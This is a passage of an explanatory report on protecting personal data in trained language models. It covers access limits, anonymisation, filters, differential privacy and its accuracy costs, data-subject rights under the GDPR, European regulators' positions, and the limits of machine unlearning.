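
Limiting access helps most against insiders and membership inference. The attack by Banaei and colleagues needs the probability the model gives each token, which a service that returns only text does not reveal. Capping the number of questions slows extraction, since a passage with a 0.1 per cent chance of appearing takes about 1,000 attempts. Restricting who can add training data also makes poisoning harder. But ordinary prompts were enough to extract the addresses from GPT-J-6B, and an organisation that publishes its model's parameters can no longer limit access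 to them. Limiting access also does not stop an employee who needs the data for their job.

Anonymisation works against every attack on the person's data, because a model cannot reveal what it never received, but it is hard to do thoroughly in free text. Names follow no fixed pattern, so Szep and colleagues combined search rules, a language model and manual checks to find them in the discharge summaries. Pseudonymisation is weaker, because the model can memorise the alias along with details that identify the patient. A search for exact copies can also miss leaks. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrased text may keep sensitive information without matching the original.

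Input filters block suspicious prompts, and output filters block replies that seem to contain personal data. These filters mainly reduce extraction. A filter can recognise a card number by its format, but personal data in a sentence such as "she asked for more time because of her treatment" has no fixed format. A filter that blocks every e-mail address also blocks the company's own. Filters do little against membership inference, in which the reply need not contain any personal data, and nothing against an insider who copies the model and runs it without the filters.

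Removing duplicates is not among the controls in the summary, though the table above is a strong argument for it.

### Differential privacy and its limits

Unlike these controls, differential privacy guarantees a limit on how much one record can change the trained model. During training, the developer caps each example's influence and adds random noise.

Let M be the training procedure, and let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in one record. M is differentially private with parameters ε and δ if, for every set S of possible models,

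Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The same must hold with D and D′ swapped. A small ε means the two datasets produce nearly the same models, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions.

The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let S be all the models for which the attacker guesses "in". If D contains the record and D′ does not, the probability on the left is the TPR and the one on the right is the FPR, so

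TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

Applying the exchanged version to the models for which the attacker guesses "out" gives a companion limit:

TPR ≤ 1 − e^(−ε) × (1 − FPR − δ).

Both limits hold, so the lower one counts. With an FPR of 0.1 per cent and δ = 0.00001, they work out as follows:

| ε | Highest possible TPR |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | 99.97% |

At ε = 1, the attacker's detection rate can hardly exceed the false-alarm rate. At ε = 8, the first formula gives a limit of almost 300 per cent, which rules out nothing, and the companion limit allows nearly certain detection.

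These are worst cases, which assume the most exposed record possible and an attacker who knows everything else in the dataset. Measured attacks usually achieve far less. The OLMo model was trained without differential privacy, and the basic attack still identified only 3.8 per cent of documents at an FPR of 1 per cent. In tests by Szep and colleagues, a model with ε = 6 produced none of the names they looked for when it gave its single most likely continuation. When they sampled many answers, differential privacy did less well than some other methods. A large ε can therefore be useful in practice, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the guarantee.

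The strength of the protection also depends on what counts as one record. When Google released VaultGemma in 2025, it was the largest open-weight model trained entirely with differential privacy, at 1 billion parameters. *VaultGemma* (VaultGemma Team, 2025) reports an ε of at most 2 for each sequence of 1,024 tokens. The guarantee covers sequences, not people, and treats repeated sequences as separate records. Google sampled some documents up to seven times. For seven copies of a sequence, the standard rule multiplies ε by seven, to 14, which makes the limit practically useless. The guarantee gives even less protection to someone whose name appears on hundreds of web pages.

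### The cost in accuracy

Google trained VaultGemma with differential privacy, tested it on about a million training samples and detected no memorisation. Every earlier Gemma model trained without differential privacy had shown some, even though Google had filtered certain personal information out of the training data.

The protection made VaultGemma much less accurate. On TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge, it scored 11.24 per cent, compared with 39.75 per cent for Gemma 3 1B, a comparable model without the protection. On the science questions of ARC-Easy, the scores were 51.78 and 71.34 per cent. The VaultGemma Team estimates that the model is about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier.

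Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026) found in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* that such models learn fewer facts and produce more false statements. In articles on scientific topics, 39.5 per cent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, against 50.4 per cent for Gemma 3. Fine-tuning an existing model with differential privacy reduced accuracy less. At ε = 8, the share of correct claims on similar topics fell from 56.1 to 53.5 per cent. In a separate test with invented facts, a small model at ε = 13 or below learned none of them, even those that appeared 60 times in each of 15 rounds of training.

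Some of this loss is intended, because differential privacy should keep out a fact that appears in only one record. But a hospital may need its model to know about a rare side effect that only a few patients have reported. If a model fills the gap with made-up information about a real person, an accuracy problem replaces the confidentiality problem.

No public source shows that the draft of ISO/IEC 27091 recommends differential privacy or sets a value for ε or a maximum TPR. ISO27001security's summary mentions privacy-enhancing technologies such as encryption and anonymisation but not differential privacy, though a summary based on a quick reading could have missed it. ETSI's own report does name differential privacy. Unless the published text contains figures, an organisation that uses differential privacy will have to choose ε itself and decide whether the guarantee should cover a sequence,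 a document or everything about one person.

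## What happens to people's rights once a model has learned from their data

Suppose the cancer patient in the chatbot example finds out in June that the broadband company trained its model on her ticket in January, and she asks the company to delete the ticket. An employee can remove it from the customer database in minutes, but that doesn't change the trained model.

### The rights at stake

ISO/IEC 29100 deals with such requests mainly under its principle of individual participation and access, which covers seeing one's data and having it corrected or removed. Withdrawing consent falls under the principle of consent and choice. The EU's GDPR makes these legal rights, adds a right to object, and normally gives a company one month to respond. *Ten-step practical AI guidance*, from Guernsey's regulator, the ODPA, similarly lists access, correction, erasure and objection among the rights that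 AI systems must respect under Guernsey law.

| Right | GDPR | In a database | In a trained model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Article 15 | Search for the customer and export her records | No search lists what the model holds about her, and its answers may be invented |
| Correction | Article 16 | Edit the field | The same parameters that produce the error also produce correct answers |
| Deletion | Article 17 | Delete the record, and later the backups | Deleting the ticket leaves the parameters as they were |
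| Objection | Article 21 | Mark the record so that nobody uses it | The mark keeps the ticket out of the next training job only |
| Withdrawal of consent | Article 7(3) | Stop using the record | Training has already happened |

Withdrawing consent does not make earlier processing unlawful, so if the woman agreed to the training in January and changed her mind in June, the training was still lawful. The right to object applies when a company relies on its "legitimate interests" instead of consent. Barczentewicz's *Meta is about to start AI training on public EU user data* quotes Article 21, which requires the company to stop unless it can show compelling grounds that override the person's interests. After a withdrawal or a successful objection, the company has to stop using her data, but it is much less clear whether running the model it trained in January counts as using her data.

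### What the draft reportedly leaves out

In its commentary on the ISO27001security website, IsecT says the draft of ISO/IEC 27091 does not adequately address the legal, commercial, technological and practical consequences if people whose data trained a model withdraw their consent and insist on deletion or correction.

The draft reportedly discusses consent management, as well as auditing, monitoring and responding to privacy violations. But ISO27001security describes these as tasks AI can support, so the passages may be about using AI as a privacy tool. Even from a very good consent system, the broadband company would only learn whose tickets to leave out the next time it trains a model. The final draft may also differ from the version IsecT skimmed in December 2025.

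Another SC 27 standard, ISO/IEC 27555, is entirely about deleting PII. It developed from a German standard, and a second edition is being voted on as a Draft International Standard (DIS). According to ISO, it provides common terms, a way to define deletion rules, and guidance on documentation and responsibilities. An organisation sorts its data into clusters and sets a deletion period for each, such as two years after a ticket is closed. The contents list in ISO (2021) also has headings on backups, logs and the duties of processors, but none on trained models.

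The standard doesn't cover legal provisions, methods of deletion or how reliable those methods are. This makes sense for databases, where deleting a row is routine, but with a model the method is the hard part. The broadband company could still apply the approach to backups by giving each version of its model an end date. If it replaced the January model in July with one trained on the current tickets, a ticket deleted in June would influence the chatbot for only another month.

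### Does a trained model contain personal data?

In July 2024, the Hamburg data protection authority put forward as its first thesis that language models store no personal data, so merely storing one is not processing under the GDPR (poklaszlo, 2024, *Do large language models store personal data?*). Its argument begins with the way a language model breaks text into tokens (Hamburg DPA, 2024). On this view, nobody can demand that a company delete anything from the model itself. People could still request information, deletion or correction concerning an AI system's inputs and outputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Published HmbBfDI position on nexus between the General Data Protection Regulation*.

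Hamburg's argument about tokens is weak. A text file also stores a name in pieces, as a number for each letter, but it still contains the name. The important question is whether someone can recover the name, and researchers have extracted some records from trained models. Hamburg's position is easier to defend if it meant that a model does not store most of its training data.

On 17 December 2024 the European Data Protection Board adopted Opinion 28/2024, which gives a different answer. The Board does not accept that every model trained on personal data is anonymous, and Varytimidou, in *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*, reports that it advised authorities to judge each model separately. A model is anonymous only if it meets two conditions, which *European Data Protection Board adopts opinion on AI Models* summarises:

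- It is unlikely that anyone could identify, directly or indirectly, the people whose data went into the model.
- It is unlikely that anyone could extract their personal data by querying it.

The Opinion does not bind companies, but national authorities are likely to follow it. It is also heavily hedged. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted "case by case" 16 times and "may" or "might" 161 times, and expects authorities to reach different conclusions. A model that only forecasts the number of support calls per day would probably pass the test, but a chatbot that can recite a ticket would not.

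Hamburg's data protection authority has apparently since given up its view. Pesch (2025) reports, citing two independent sources, that it did so expressly at a hearing in Cologne on Meta's AI training. Germany's federal data protection authority wrote in July 2025 that models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim (BfDI, 2025).

The law firm VISCHER (2024) takes a position between the two. It argues that a model contains only the few personal data it has memorised, in pseudonymised form, and that the prompt is the key to them. Whether anyone is reasonably likely to use that key depends on the application. This view fits a later judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, *EDPS v SRB* (September 2025). According to Mondaq's *Signposts from Luxembourg*, the court held that pseudonymised data can be personal for the organisation that holds the key and anonymous for a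 recipient who cannot identify anyone. The case was not about AI models. If its reasoning extends to them, the January model could contain personal data for the broadband company, which knows its customers, but not for a foreign firm that buys the model.

Under Hamburg's original view, the company could answer the woman's request by blocking certain outputs. The Board would require it either to show that nobody is likely to extract her data from the model or to act on the model itself. A task force of the Board wrote in May 2024 that "technical impossibility cannot be invoked to justify non-compliance", according to Bloomberg Tax's *Personal Info in AI Models Threatens Split in US, EU Approach*.

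### Objecting before the training starts

Honouring an objection takes little work before training, and European regulators have focused on that stage. The Opinion suggests leaving a reasonable time between collecting data and using it, as well as offering an unconditional opt-out, according to Mondaq's *EDPB opinion on AI models and data protection compliance*. Meta offers such an opt-out to users and non-users, which Barczentewicz notes is more than Article 21 expressly requires.

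Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) supervises many of the largest technology companies because their European headquarters are there. Its report *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) covers about 180 AI products and services from 2021 to 2025 and has separate chapters on the right to object and on data minimisation. In its announcement, the DPC (2026) says it secured significant improvements in minimisation and that most of its dealings with companies over AI ended in recommendations.

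Individual cases give a better idea of what this means:

- LinkedIn reduced the personal data it would use for training, excluded users under 18 and added filters for sensitive information. Users can object through their account settings, according to Open Legal Blog Archive's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI training* (2025).
- Meta left private posts out, filtered its datasets and its models' outputs, and provided objection forms. The DPC said it was monitoring these so that everyone concerned could object (Data Protection Commission, *DPC statement on Meta AI*).

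People can object to training only if they know about it. Transparency was an issue in 72 per cent of the decisions by the DPC's supervisors, according to *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements* (Woollacott, 2026). The DPC told companies that explaining afterwards does not make up for failing to inform people first.

Sometimes even good notices cannot reach the people affected. If a man lets an AI agent read his e-mail, it also reads his sister's messages to him, and she may know nothing about the agent. On 4 December 2026 the Data Protection Commission (DPC) announced that several companies had planned to train models on data from private messages and had now committed not to. Its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) describes such training as "not compliant with the GDPR" and warns companies not to train on special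 category data, such as health data, unless they fully comply with the GDPR. The cancer patient's ticket contains health data, so the broadband company should have had a specific legal ground for using it or left it out.

The right to object may soon matter more. On 21 October 2026 the EU's member states approved a Council position, not yet law, that would change the GDPR to presume a legitimate interest in processing personal data for AI. Processing on that basis would not require consent, so people would often have none to withdraw. The text refers to the existing right to object, but noyb, which campaigns against the change, argues in *AI* (2026) that this adds no real safeguard because the right would apply anyway.

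The Council of Europe, which is separate from the EU, has been drafting guidelines on language models under its data protection treaty, Convention 108. Its committee was still working on them in June 2026, according to *50th plenary meeting of the Committee of Convention 108 (T-PD)* (Council of Europe, 2026). *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a draft of 26 August was due for adoption in November. No record of its adoption had turned up by early December. The draft creates no new rights, but it notes that a system may process personal data in intermediate steps even if none appears in the input or the final output. A company that searches only its chat logs could therefore give an incomplete answer to an access request.

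### Removing data after training

A company that wants to remove someone's influence from a finished model has four main options.

The quickest option is to filter the chatbot's outputs, blocking the woman's name and anything resembling her ticket. But the model's parameters stay the same, and the company has to keep her name on a blocking list to hide it. The filter may also block outputs about another customer with the same name.

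Retraining from scratch without the ticket is the most reliable method. If no copy remains elsewhere in the data, the new model cannot have learned from it. The broadband company can feasibly repeat its fine-tuning on 100,000 tickets, but a supplier that trained the underlying model on a large part of the web can hardly retrain it for every request.

Sharded training makes retraining faster. The developer divides the data into separate parts, called shards, trains one model on each and combines the models' answers. Bourtoule and colleagues (2021), who proposed the method in *Machine Unlearning*, also saved intermediate versions of each model, so that retraining could restart from just before the deleted record was added. In their tests, the method removed records 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on a dataset of purchases, and 2.45 times as fast on images of house numbers.

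With 20 equal shards, each holds 5 per cent of the data, or 5,000 tickets. One deletion therefore means retraining on at most 5 per cent. The saving shrinks quickly as requests accumulate. If 20 deletions fall at random, the chance that a given shard escapes all of them is 0.95^20, or about 0.36. The expected share of shards that need retraining is

1 − 0.95^20 ≈ 0.64,

or about 13 of the 20. With 60 deletions it is about 95 per cent. Handling the 20 requests one at a time would be worse still, at up to 20 × 5 = 100 per cent of the data, so the company should collect them and retrain once, within the legal deadline.

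The same arithmetic applies to a single customer's 20 tickets if the company scatters them at random, so it should put all of a person's tickets in one shard. Sharding also lowers quality, because each model learns from only a twentieth of the data. Running 20 language models for every reply is also expensive.

Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly. A common method trains it a little further to make it worse at predicting the unwanted text while keeping its other abilities. Ideally, the result would be indistinguishable from a model retrained without the text. A formal guarantee can take the same form as differential privacy, with ε and δ limiting how far the unlearned model may differ from the retrained one. Researchers can prove such limits for some simple kinds of model. For large language models, developers usually have to rely on tests, and the results are discouraging.

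In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2025), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested models that had been treated to remove their knowledge of certain books and news articles. When the unlearning method was designed to preserve the model's general abilities, the models retained an average of 21 per cent of the unwanted knowledge. After the researchers rounded the parameters to 4 bits each, a routine way of making a model cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83 per cent. These unlearning methods change each parameter only slightly, and rounding can cancel the change. A company could therefore restore deleted data by accident.

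In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the facts they should have forgotten, then tested them on other such facts that could not be guessed from the first group. The models regained 88 per cent of the accuracy they had before unlearning, so much of the information had apparently never been removed. Neither experiment used customer records, and newer methods may hold up better. But a company that tests only whether the chatbot still repeats the ticket could easily conclude that the ticket is gone when it is not.

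### What guidance could usefully ask for

A guidance standard cannot settle whether a model contains personal data, and recommending one unlearning method would be unwise while the evidence is this poor. The standard could still recommend measures that make it possible to answer people's requests about their data. No public source shows whether the draft of ISO/IEC 27091 does so.

Records of where data came from are the most useful of these. If the broadband company cannot say which model versions learned from the woman's ticket, it can neither answer her properly nor retrain the right shard. Keeping every old training set to answer questions about it would conflict with data minimisation, because it would create another store of sensitive data. A list of ticket numbers, legal grounds and model versions would usually be enough. Other SC 27 work could help. According to IPEN, ISO/IEC TS 27560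 sets out a structure for recording consent throughout its life, and project 5181 deals with the origin of data.

The company should also tell customers about the limits on deletion before it collects their data. If it replaces the model only every July, it should say that a deletion may take months to reach the chatbot, though disclosing the delay does not make it lawful. If it uses approximate unlearning, it should test the version it releases, after any rounding of the model's weights.

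Finally, guidance could recommend that companies answer each request in writing. The company might tell the woman that it deleted her ticket on 12 June, that the January model had learned from it, that a filter now blocks the details and that a model trained without the ticket will replace the old one on 1 July. If it refuses part of her request, it should explain why and tell her where she can complain.
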